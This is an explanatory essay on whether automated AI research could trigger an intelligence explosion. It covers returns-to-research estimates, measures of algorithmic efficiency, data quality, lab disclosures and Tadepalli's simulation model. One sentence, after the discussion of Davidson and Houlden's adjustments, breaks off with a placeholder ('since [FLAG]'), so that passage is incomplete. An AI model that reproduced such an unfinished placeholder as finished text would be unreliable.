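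Clark sees at least a 60% chance that a leading model will autonomously train its own successor by the end of 2028. The estimate for 2027 is only about 30%, because Clark thinks progress still needs some creativity that AI hasn't convincingly shown. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, Clark will conclude that current methods are fundamentally deficient and that people will have to invent something new. Clark repeated the forecast that week to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) and said that the trend would, if anything, speed up.

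Clark forecasts full automation, which doesn't by itself imply an intelligence explosion. The forecast is one person's judgement of mostly public evidence, and he helps run a company that is trying to make it come true.

The evidence that AI can be creative has grown stronger since May. That month, Clark cited a project in which mathematicians used a Gemini model on about 700 of Erdős's problems and got 13 solutions, one of which they thought was interesting. In a later issue, Clark reported that a system built on an unreleased Anthropic model had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008 and concerns when quantum computers have an exponential advantage. The system had a complete proof on the third day. This result weakens one of Clark's reasons for caution about 2027, though it comes from mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

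### Letting AI teach itself the missing skills

Another reply to Reed is that AI might be able to make the week-long patches itself. Training a model in a new skill with known methods is routine research. Someone notices a weakness, builds an environment or collects examples, trains the model, and checks that it has improved without getting worse elsewhere. People do most of this now. If AI could do all of it, each generation of models could train the next in whatever skills were missing, possibly including those needed to invent new methods. Skills would still need practice, as Reed says, but AI could arrange that practice itself.

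This would need no breakthrough at the start, so it could happen before AI automates the most original research. A commenter in the discussion of *Sparks of RSI?* thinks that if recursive self-improvement came as early as 2026 or 2027, routine research would be the cause. But the idea didn't notably change the commenter's overall timelines.

Good tasks for training an AI to do research are hard to find, and so are trustworthy ways to score them. For coding, an AI can write thousands of problems and keep those whose answers it can check. To teach a model when to abandon a research direction, it would need many realistic projects and a way to tell which decisions were right. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, an October 2026 post about language-model tests, Lambert writes that "hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard". Automated routine research would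 help most with the easy part, which is raising scores on a chosen test. It could still help with the hard part by building many candidate tests for people to choose from, since perhaps fifty in a thousand might be good even if the rest were mediocre.

### Why the same evidence persuades both sides

Toner and colleagues found that participants in their workshop could explain away evidence against their own view. For example, leading models at the time had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could say that the models only lacked good software tools and would catch up once they had them.

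People also disagree about what successes mean, such as whether automated coding is the start of an intelligence explosion or just the easy part. FrontierML could divide them similarly. Opus 5.5 achieved almost 90% of the human's gain with $200, which looks close to parity, but every task came with a description and a few examples for checking progress.

Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because every capability it can measure, including the quality of Claude's code, has followed the same rising curve. A sceptic would answer that a stall is most likely to come from skills nobody has learned to measure. Toner and colleagues similarly point out that obstacles may not have appeared yet either because they don't exist or because research hasn't reached them.

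Toner and colleagues suggest checking whether models need less data to learn new tasks as AI takes over more of the research. A drop in the data needed would support Davidson against Reed. Toner and colleagues would also watch whether people keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do. For strategy and leadership, they suggest tracking how quickly models climb the lower rungs of the ladder, since direct evidence of progress at the top may not appear until shortly before full automation.

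## Whether returns to research effort are strong enough for progress to accelerate

If AI research were fully automated, progress would keep accelerating only if r, the returns to software research, were above 1. Growth in the AI workforce would then more than make up for ideas getting harder to find.

### The growth equation

Economists usually describe this balance with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software:

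growth rate of A = θ × E^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is software efficiency, E is the current amount of research, and θ is a constant. The symbol ^ means "to the power of".

The exponent λ (lambda) measures duplication of effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make software improve twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it improve only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or have to wait for each other. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

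With human researchers, steady progress requires a growing staff. Efficiency grows at a constant rate only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β, which requires efficiency to grow r = λ/β times as fast as the staff. If the number of researchers doubles every two years and r is 1.5, efficiency doubles 1.5 times every two years. So we can estimate r from history by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort.

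Now let AI supply the research, with a fixed stock of chips. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, and progress accelerates. That is the same as saying that r is greater than 1. If r is exactly 1, software keeps improving at a constant percentage rate, and if r is below 1, progress slows down.

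Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.8, so r is 1.25. Each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate that a given group of researchers can achieve by 43%, but it also doubles the number of researchers, so overall software improves about 15% faster than before. The growing difficulty of finding ideas is therefore an argument against an intelligence explosion only if it increases fast enough to offset the added researchers.

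### How long each doubling takes

The arithmetic is simplest if λ is 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. In Forethought's toy model, the fizzle corresponds to an r of about 0.63 and the explosion to an r of about 1.7. The table shows other values, assuming that the first doubling takes one month.

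| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 4.8 months | 24.6 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 11 days | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.3 days | 3.3 months |

Even with r at 0.8, software would become about a thousand times as efficient (ten doublings) in only about two years if the first doubling were that fast. Eth and Davidson give a similar example with r at 0.7, where efficiency rises about 30-fold in a little under a year before progress becomes much slower.

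If r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction f of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings would take a finite time. If the first doubling takes one month, the total would be 1/(1 − f) months, which is 9.2 months if r is 1.2 and 3.4 months if r is 2.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains why accelerating progress needn't lead to infinite efficiency, even in theory. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI has to find an improvement, build it into a new system, and put that system to work before the next round can start. If each round takes at least a day, only about 280 rounds fit into 9.2 months, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite. For example, if some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, that would be alarming,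 but the measure would stay finite however long the pattern continued. The condition on r is therefore best read as a test of whether progress speeds up while the equation holds.

If λ is below 1, each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. For a given r, λ doesn't affect whether progress accelerates, but it strongly affects how quickly. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last if λ is 1, but only about 3% less if λ is 0.3.

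### Chess engines and other software

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much stronger each change makes it. Extra computing time also makes a chess program stronger, by a known amount, so Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, could convert each gain in strength into an equivalent saving in computation. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Their central estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

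That is below the threshold, but only by a little more than one standard error. Each test uses computation as well as a programmer's time, so the number of tests isn't a pure measure of labour, and chess programs aren't much like language models. Still, this is the only case with a detailed record of both effort and results over a decade, and Epoch AI gives it more weight than its estimates for other kinds of software.

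For those, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years, which they compared with the number of people publishing in the field. The central estimates were 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems. The uncertainty is large because each estimate relies on a single growth rate, and the range for image recognition was 0.8 to 2.4.

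All of these are high compared with Epoch AI's estimates of 0.25 to 0.32 for the economy as a whole, but low compared with estimates for computer hardware. Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate by Davidson of about 7 for hardware overall and 5 for graphics chips, though these count spending rather than people and may be too high. So an r above 1 wouldn't be surprising for a technology that has improved as quickly as AI.

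### From image recognition to automated AI research

None of these fields is quite the one we want to know about, so Eth and Davidson adjusted the estimates by judgement. They allowed for up to a doubling of r because better fine-tuning, better scaffolds and faster models add to the gains from better training. They allowed for perhaps another doubling because software progress also gives AI new abilities, which measures of efficiency miss. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4 for r, which they cut to between 0.5 and 2 because the number of chips would stop growing.

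Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts from the estimate for image recognition and sets out similar adjustments one at a time.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
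| Fine-tuning, scaffolds and prompts improve too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer pick the easy ideas that each new scale of hardware opens up | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI research is fully automated | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden's final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6. They assume a log-uniform distribution over this range, so r is as likely to be between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. This puts the probability that r is above 1 at a little under 60%.

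The second row is based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, and on studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. This is weak evidence for doubling the estimate. If we leave out this gain and count only the cost of running AI, Davidson and Houlden put r at 1 to 2. Subtracting for fixed hardware and worsening returns would probably bring it below 1. The case for acceleration therefore depends a lot on smarter researchers being worth more than additional ones.

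I find this believable in general, since [FLAG]

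## How fast algorithmic efficiency is rising, and why estimates differ

Estimates of r divide the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort, so their accuracy depends on the efficiency figure used. Published figures for efficiency growth range from about 1.1× to about 6× per year, largely because researchers use the same term for different quantities.

### Holding performance fixed

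Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance, such as a certain error in predicting text, and tracking how much compute developers need to reach it. Suppose the best methods of January 2023 needed 8 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and those of January 2026 need 5 × 10²². The requirement has fallen 16-fold in three years, which is four halvings, or one every nine months.

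Economists often give such rates in log points, calculated by taking the natural logarithm of the total gain and dividing it by the number of years. The natural logarithm of 16 is 2.77, so the rate here is 0.92 log points a year. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of 0.92 converts this back to a yearly multiple of about 2.5. Log points are convenient because they can be added. If training compute grows 4.5 times a year, or 1.5 log points, and efficiency grows by 0.92 log points, effective compute grows by 2.42 log points, or about 11 times a year.

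Researchers estimate efficiency gains indirectly, because nobody retrains a model to the same error every year to measure the compute required. One method is to collect results from many published models and estimate statistically how performance depended on compute and on the date. But newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. Training old and new designs side by side separates the two effects more clearly, but is affordable only for small models.

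### What the main estimates measure

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues statistically analyzed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is the standard historical estimate, but it covers only pretraining, and its data end before developers began training models to reason at length.

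In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and other colleagues used a broader measure of performance that combined many benchmarks into one scale of capability. This let them compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmarks. On this scale, efficiency rose about sixfold a year.

A third estimate is for running models (inference) rather than training them. *The price of progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, measures the cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After adjusting for chips getting about 1.3 times cheaper a year, the paper finds that the inference compute needed for the same score fell 3.2-fold a year.

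Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts several of these estimates into log points and adds one for image recognition.

| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Log points a year | Times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models' error after pretraining | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark score | 1.79 | 6 |
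| *The price of progress* | Score on GPQA Diamond, counting inference compute | 1.17 | 3.2 |
| Image recognition | Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs | 0.92 | 2.5 |

These estimates differ less than they seem to. The interval for the 2024 estimate runs from 1.8 to 6.3 times a year, and the interval for the inference estimate runs from 1.5 to 6.8, so sixfold a year is just inside both.

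The benchmark figure should also be higher because models can improve a great deal after pretraining, and a measure based on pretraining misses those gains. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss (a measure of error in predicting text) but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among open-weight reasoning models that predicted text equally well after pretraining, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier.

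A training measure also leaves out the additional inference compute that some of that extra progress requires. Reasoning models do better partly because they write out long chains of thought, which takes more compute for each answer. By one estimate, the switch to reasoning improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. A company with a fixed stock of chips would get better automated researchers from such a switch, but could run fewer of them.

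The inference figure is therefore the most relevant to a software intelligence explosion, because it bears directly on how many automated researchers a given set of chips can run, but it is based on a small number of open models between April 2024 and November 2025. Prices are also an unreliable guide to efficiency. Before any adjustment, the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Developers can also reduce the compute a model needs to run by using more to train it, typically cutting inference compute by a factor of ten in exchange for 10 to 100 times as much training compute. This appears in the price data as an efficiency gain, but a company with no spare chips would have to take the extra training compute from other uses.

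### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same fraction of compute in a small model as in a huge one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of the innovations saved less than half of the compute, and their savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold reduction in compute compared with the LSTM, an older design, but the reduction in a model with all the changes was only 7.9-fold.

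This was far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain in small models, even with generous allowances for innovations they could not test, such as better data.

Most of the missing progress seems to depend on scale. The transformer, which replaced the LSTM, needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy level of error and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The gap widens in larger models, reaching about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets. At 2023 budgets, switching from the LSTM to an early form of transformer gives a 352-fold gain. The other big scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute better between a bigger model and more text. A 2020 recipe by Jared Kaplan and colleagues favoured bigger models too strongly, and correcting this with the 2022 "Chinchilla" recipe gave a 3.7-fold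 gain at 2023 budgets. The changes that work equally well at any scale together added only 2.6-fold.

These multiply to about 3,360-fold, or a factor of 2.1 a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that, measured in logarithms. The extrapolation is very long, since the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. A better-tuned LSTM could also narrow the gap. But even if the 352 figure is very inaccurate, the general pattern is probably right, because the gap was already widening in the experiments.

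If so, much of the progress that looked like a steady series of discoveries came from one, the transformer, which helped more each year as developers bought more chips. The other gains that Gundlach and colleagues can account for multiply to less than tenfold. Even if all of them had come in the six years after 2017, they would have raised efficiency by less than 1.5 times a year. Epoch AI had suspected that software progress depends on hardware in this way, because the two have historically improved at similarly rapid rates.

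The measured rate also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. If a developer trained such models with more compute every year and discovered nothing new, their efficiency would appear to grow by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer. They would be twice as efficient as the transformer in every year, so the ratio would not change.

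This matters for a software explosion because training compute would stop growing, so old discoveries would stop becoming more valuable. Davidson (2026) agrees in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this lowers r, but thinks the effect is small, given how AI companies probably measure progress. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so efficiency appears to have risen 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a model with the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget of 10²⁵. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that smaller model, the true gain is 2.5-fold.

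Measured in log points, the correction lowers the estimate by about a quarter. It is modest because compute only tripled between the two models, whereas compute grew by many orders of magnitude between the LSTMs of 2012 and the transformers of 2023. I think Davidson's reply works for a company's private year-on-year figures, but the public historical estimates, which most calculations of r have had to use, need a much bigger correction.

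Scale-dependent gains also take a lot of compute to find. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a new design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. A researcher who tests it only at 10²⁰ sees a 10% improvement, which is easy to mistake for noise. If the advantage grows steadily, tests at 10²¹ and 10²² would show factors of about 1.4 and 1.8, and that trend would be hard to miss. But the three tests together use 111 times as much compute as the first alone. Some designs may do worse than the old one in small models, and a researcher would normally discard those.

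How much weight to give this evidence is a matter of judgement. Tadepalli takes a weighted average of four rates, giving half the weight to inference and a sixth each to pretraining, image recognition and the scale-independent gains, which grew by only 0.09 log points a year. The result is 0.92 log points a year, or 2.5 times a year. Leaving out the scale-independent gains and keeping the other weights in proportion would raise it to 1.08, or about 3 times a year. This matters because Tadepalli's conclusion about an explosion is more sensitive to this rate than to any other input.

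### Better data or better algorithms

"Algorithmic progress" usually means the improvement left after accounting for compute, so it includes better data. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that the name is misleading because better data explains most of that improvement.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the gains from better models and better data. They compared the design of GPT-2, from 2019, with that of the much newer OLMo 2. They also compared two datasets: OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and UltraFineWeb, a far larger 2025 collection filtered by a classifier trained to pick out useful text. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for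 about two thirds of the combined reduction.

Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less. One reason for caution is that 10¹⁹ operations is a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so the test would miss most of any gain that appears only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, may understate the gains from data. They did not test data, and cite a comparison in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of each other. They also measured error in predicting text, which may not show how much better data helps a model answer questions or write code.

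Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that most software progress might come from data quality, and warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Beren thinks that true algorithmic progress has recently begun to contribute more, through reinforcement learning, new model designs from DeepSeek and Google, and the Muon training method. But even these gains are hard to separate from better data. Reinforcement learning requires a model to succeed at some of its tasks so that it has something to learn from, and it started to work partly because better data had produced models good enough to do that.

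For an intelligence explosion, the label matters less than whether AI could keep producing the gains by itself. An automated researcher could write a better filter for web text, since that is ordinary software work, but the gains are limited because a developer can remove the duplicates from a collection only once. Buying worked solutions from human experts, however, depends on people and money outside the automated research process.

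Data made with other models is harder to classify. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 1,000 units of compute, then uses 50 more to have it write practice problems with answers. A small model trained on these problems with 100 units matches one that used to need 400. If we count only the small model's own training, it is four times as efficient. Including the 50 units reduces this to 2.7 times, and including the large model's training as well would wipe out the gain, unless that compute were divided among many small models. The information needed to make this adjustment is rarely available for public estimates.

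The most capable model has no stronger teacher, so it can't improve in quite the same way. It can still generate problems with checkable answers for its successor, but this uses compute that could have gone to experiments. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data limits would slow an explosion but not prevent it. That seems plausible for AI research, but it means that a rate measured while companies were buying ever more human data may be too high for a loop without a growing supply of it.

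### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

Outside researchers have had to guess how much compute the leading companies use. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years.

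According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the total includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" allows for exceptions, and that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

If outsiders overestimated the compute behind these models, they probably also underestimated the efficiency of Anthropic's software. The 2025 benchmark study attributed only slightly more than half of the growth in capability to software, but Kaplan's account suggests a larger share, at least at Anthropic. But the company may be unusual. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently than its competitors, although the company can't see their figures. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms,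 even if training runs barely grow.

Kaplan's statement doesn't settle the dispute about data, since "algorithmic progress" usually includes data. It also doesn't mean that Anthropic could have made the same progress with few chips, since experiments need compute too. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

OpenAI's Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reported how well 13 of the company's models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict a fixed sample from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

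A burst of better algorithms could explain this, but more compute also lowers error, so a falling error doesn't by itself show a gain in efficiency. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and a larger compute budget almost at once. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to know how much compute each model used. The test Davidson describes, in which a company uses its newest recipe to train a model on the previous year's budget, would be better still.

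## What happens when some tasks stay with humans

More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but extra copies don't help with work that AI can't do. Suppose AI does 90% of the research work instantly and for free, while people do the other 10% at their old speed. If every project needs all kinds of work in fixed proportions, output can rise at most tenfold (Amdahl's law), because the staff can now spend all their time on the remaining tenth of the work. If AI takes over 99%, the limit is a hundredfold.

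Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption. People with too little time to choose experiments carefully could let AI run a hundred small pilots and pick from the results. Plentiful automated work would then partly make up for scarce human work, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, would be above 0. If h is the share of the work that only humans can do, Tadepalli shows that the most research a company can produce is

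(1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

times its old output. With h at 10%, this limit is 10 if σ is 0, 100 if σ is 0.5, and about 370 if σ is 0.61. People who agree about how much AI can automate may therefore still disagree enormously about the effect.

Economists call the scarce tasks "weak links". To measure how much they have mattered to American business, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that 87% of productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if companies had kept improving their machines but never used them for new tasks. In their most dramatic simulation, where AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes only around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. An AI company could change much faster than an economy full of factories and shops, but it has weak links too. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and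 Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Explosive growth may not require automating every task. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts the weak-link papers with a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

### Capability and efficiency

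Tadepalli's October 2026 model applies this idea to AI research. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit of inference compute. The usual growth equation treats research as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli's counterexample is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

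In the model, a company has a fixed staff and a fixed number of chips. People can do any task. AI can do only some, and on those it is interchangeable with people. Doing more of one task only partly makes up for doing less of another. The company assigns people and AI to tasks to maximize research output. The table shows the results when σ is 0.5, with output set to 1 for the staff working without AI.

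| AI labour, as a multiple of the human staff | Output if AI can do 90% of tasks | Output if AI can do 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 10 | 10 |
| 99 times | 55 | 100 |
| 9,999 times | 99 | 5,050 |

When AI labour is nine times the human staff, teaching AI more tasks doesn't raise output, because the same amount of labour has to cover more tasks. If AI can do only 90% of tasks, increasing its labour from 99 to 9,999 times the staff less than doubles output, because the people doing the other 10% limit how much gets done.

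### The two conditions for an explosion

Progress follows the same growth equation as before, in which λ measures duplication of effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Here A stands for the overall level of AI technology. As A rises, the AI labour that the chips can supply grows in proportion to A^η, and the human-only share h shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). Progress keeps accelerating only if both of these hold:

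efficiency returns = λη / β > 1

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

Efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles each time cumulative research doubles. This is the familiar r, applied to running models. Capability returns are the same measure for the limit set by human work, (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ)). In the long run, the lower of the two returns determines whether progress speeds up.

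If efficiency returns are 2 and capability returns are 0.8, AI labour becomes abundant, but the human tasks don't shrink quickly enough and eventually limit progress. If these values are reversed, AI can do nearly everything, but the company can't run enough copies to keep up as new ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth. A fixed population of automated researchers would run into harder and harder problems, just as a fixed population of human researchers would.

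In this model, h never reaches zero. Forethought asked what would happen after full automation, whereas Tadepalli shows that an explosion doesn't require it. A staff of 1,000 could concentrate on 10% of the work, then 1%, then 0.1%, giving each remaining task far more attention. This makes the theory easier to test, because we can measure the speed of automation today. But the theory assumes that 1,000 people could usefully work on a thousandth of the research. That might be true of checking results, but hardly of choosing the company's main research direction.

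### Turning time horizons into an automated share

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates how fast h is shrinking from METR's time horizons. This takes four assumptions:

1. The difficulty of a task is the time a skilled person needs to do it.
2. AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer.
3. Tasks count in proportion to their length, so an eight-hour task counts for eight times as much as a one-hour task.
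4. Above a certain length, working hours follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k).

With a Pareto distribution, each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining human-only work. Tadepalli's central estimate of k is 1.31. Since 2^(−1.31) is about 0.4, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work and leaves about 40% to humans.

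Tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the hours in the METR tasks behind this estimate. Starting from there, the formula leaves 30% to humans at a horizon of eight hours, 12% at 16 hours and 5% at 32 hours. Using a horizon with an 80% success rate instead of 50% would change the level but not the trend, because METR found that both horizons double at the same rate.

Taken literally, this means that Claude Opus 4.6, with its horizon of about 12 hours, could already do more than 80% of the work in February 2026. Seven months later, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" only 26% of its AI R&D (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The two figures measure different things, since staff may not hand over everything Claude could do, and leading a piece of work is probably a higher standard than succeeding at it half the time. Tadepalli's argument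 also depends only on how fast the human share shrinks. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that METR's tasks are easier for AI than research work of the same length.

A company could measure the human share directly. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. It published only the totals, so Tadepalli could not use the individual ratings. If Anthropic repeated the exercise every few months, outsiders could see how fast the human share was falling without inferring it from benchmarks.

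### An explosion in 49% of simulations

Tadepalli estimates the returns by dividing the yearly rate of each kind of progress by the growth rate of research staff at leading companies. Staff grows by about 0.86 log points (2.4-fold) a year and efficiency by 0.92, so efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

The calculation of capability returns starts with the time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown by 1.93 log points a year. Only 46% of that growth counts, because Tadepalli attributes the rest to larger training runs, which would stop growing if the stock of chips were fixed. Multiplying the remaining growth by k gives the rate at which the human-only share shrinks. Dividing that rate by the growth of research staff and by 1 − σ, with σ at 0.61, gives capability returns of 3.45. This means that each doubling of cumulative research cuts the human-only share by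 a factor of 2.5 and raises the limit on research about 11-fold.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing all six inputs at random from ranges based on published evidence.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |

Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the simulations, so those ended in an explosion. In another 37%, only efficiency returns were too low. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck.

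The 49% is the share of simulations that explode when the inputs come from ranges Tadepalli chose, in a model that may be wrong. Tadepalli stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion. The result depends heavily on those ranges. The median capability returns in the simulations were 2.01, well below the central estimate of 3.45, partly because Tadepalli drew σ evenly from 0 to 0.83, and most of that range is below 0.61. Nobody has measured σ between human and AI researchers. The 0.61 comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the whole economy.

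The rate of efficiency progress matters most. Among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, none exploded, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs would remove only 24%. (The rest comes from how the efficiency rate combines with the other inputs.)

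The growth rate of research effort is also uncertain. Counting compute for experiments as well as staff raises it to about 1.15 log points a year, which reduces efficiency returns to 0.8. Counting only research and engineering staff across the whole sector lowers it to 23% a year, which increases efficiency returns to 4.4. The dates also don't match, because the staff figures begin in late 2022, well before the main efficiency estimate.

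Tadepalli calculates that lowering efficiency returns by about 6% would rule out an explosion in the model, and suggests that regulators who want to slow AI could target efficiency. But plausible estimates range from 0.8 to 4.4, so nobody knows whether a 6% cut would be enough, or whether any cut is needed. The comparison between the two returns is more reliable because both use the same figure for research effort, so errors in that figure cancel out. The comparison still depends on the estimate of how quickly AI is running out of human-only tasks to automate.

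### Fifteen long tasks

That estimate rests on little data. METR's suite has 96 tasks with suitable measured human times, and only 15 took longer than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours. The result also changes with the cutoff for a "long" task, as the table shows. The capability returns in the table use central values for the other inputs.

| Tasks used to estimate k | k | Human-only work automated per doubling of the horizon | Capability returns |
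|---|---|---|---|
| METR tasks over four hours (15) | 1.31 | 60% | 3.5 |
| METR tasks over two hours (19) | 0.73 | 40% | 1.9 |
| METR tasks over one hour (27) | 0.52 | 30% | 1.4 |
| Open-source programming issues over four hours (21) | 1.87 | 73% | 4.9 |

All of these are above 1, but they may be too high. Real research includes projects that last for months, and a collection of tasks that leaves them out makes long work look rarer than it is. As the horizon grows, the remaining work then seems to run out faster than it really would. The programming issues have the same problem, because the researchers who collected them asked developers for issues that would take two hours or less.

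Tadepalli also looks at GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, the longest taking 605 hours. It gives a k of 1.34, but this is based on the number of tasks, whereas the model uses hours, so the figure is only apparently in line with the central estimate. Long tasks contain a disproportionate share of the hours. If the number of tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−1.34), the hours in those tasks are proportional to T^(−0.34). Each doubling of the horizon would then automate just 21% of the remaining work, and capability returns would be about 0.9. This calculation depends heavily on the single longest task, and GDPval is not about AI research, but it still weakens the case that capability is comfortably above the threshold.

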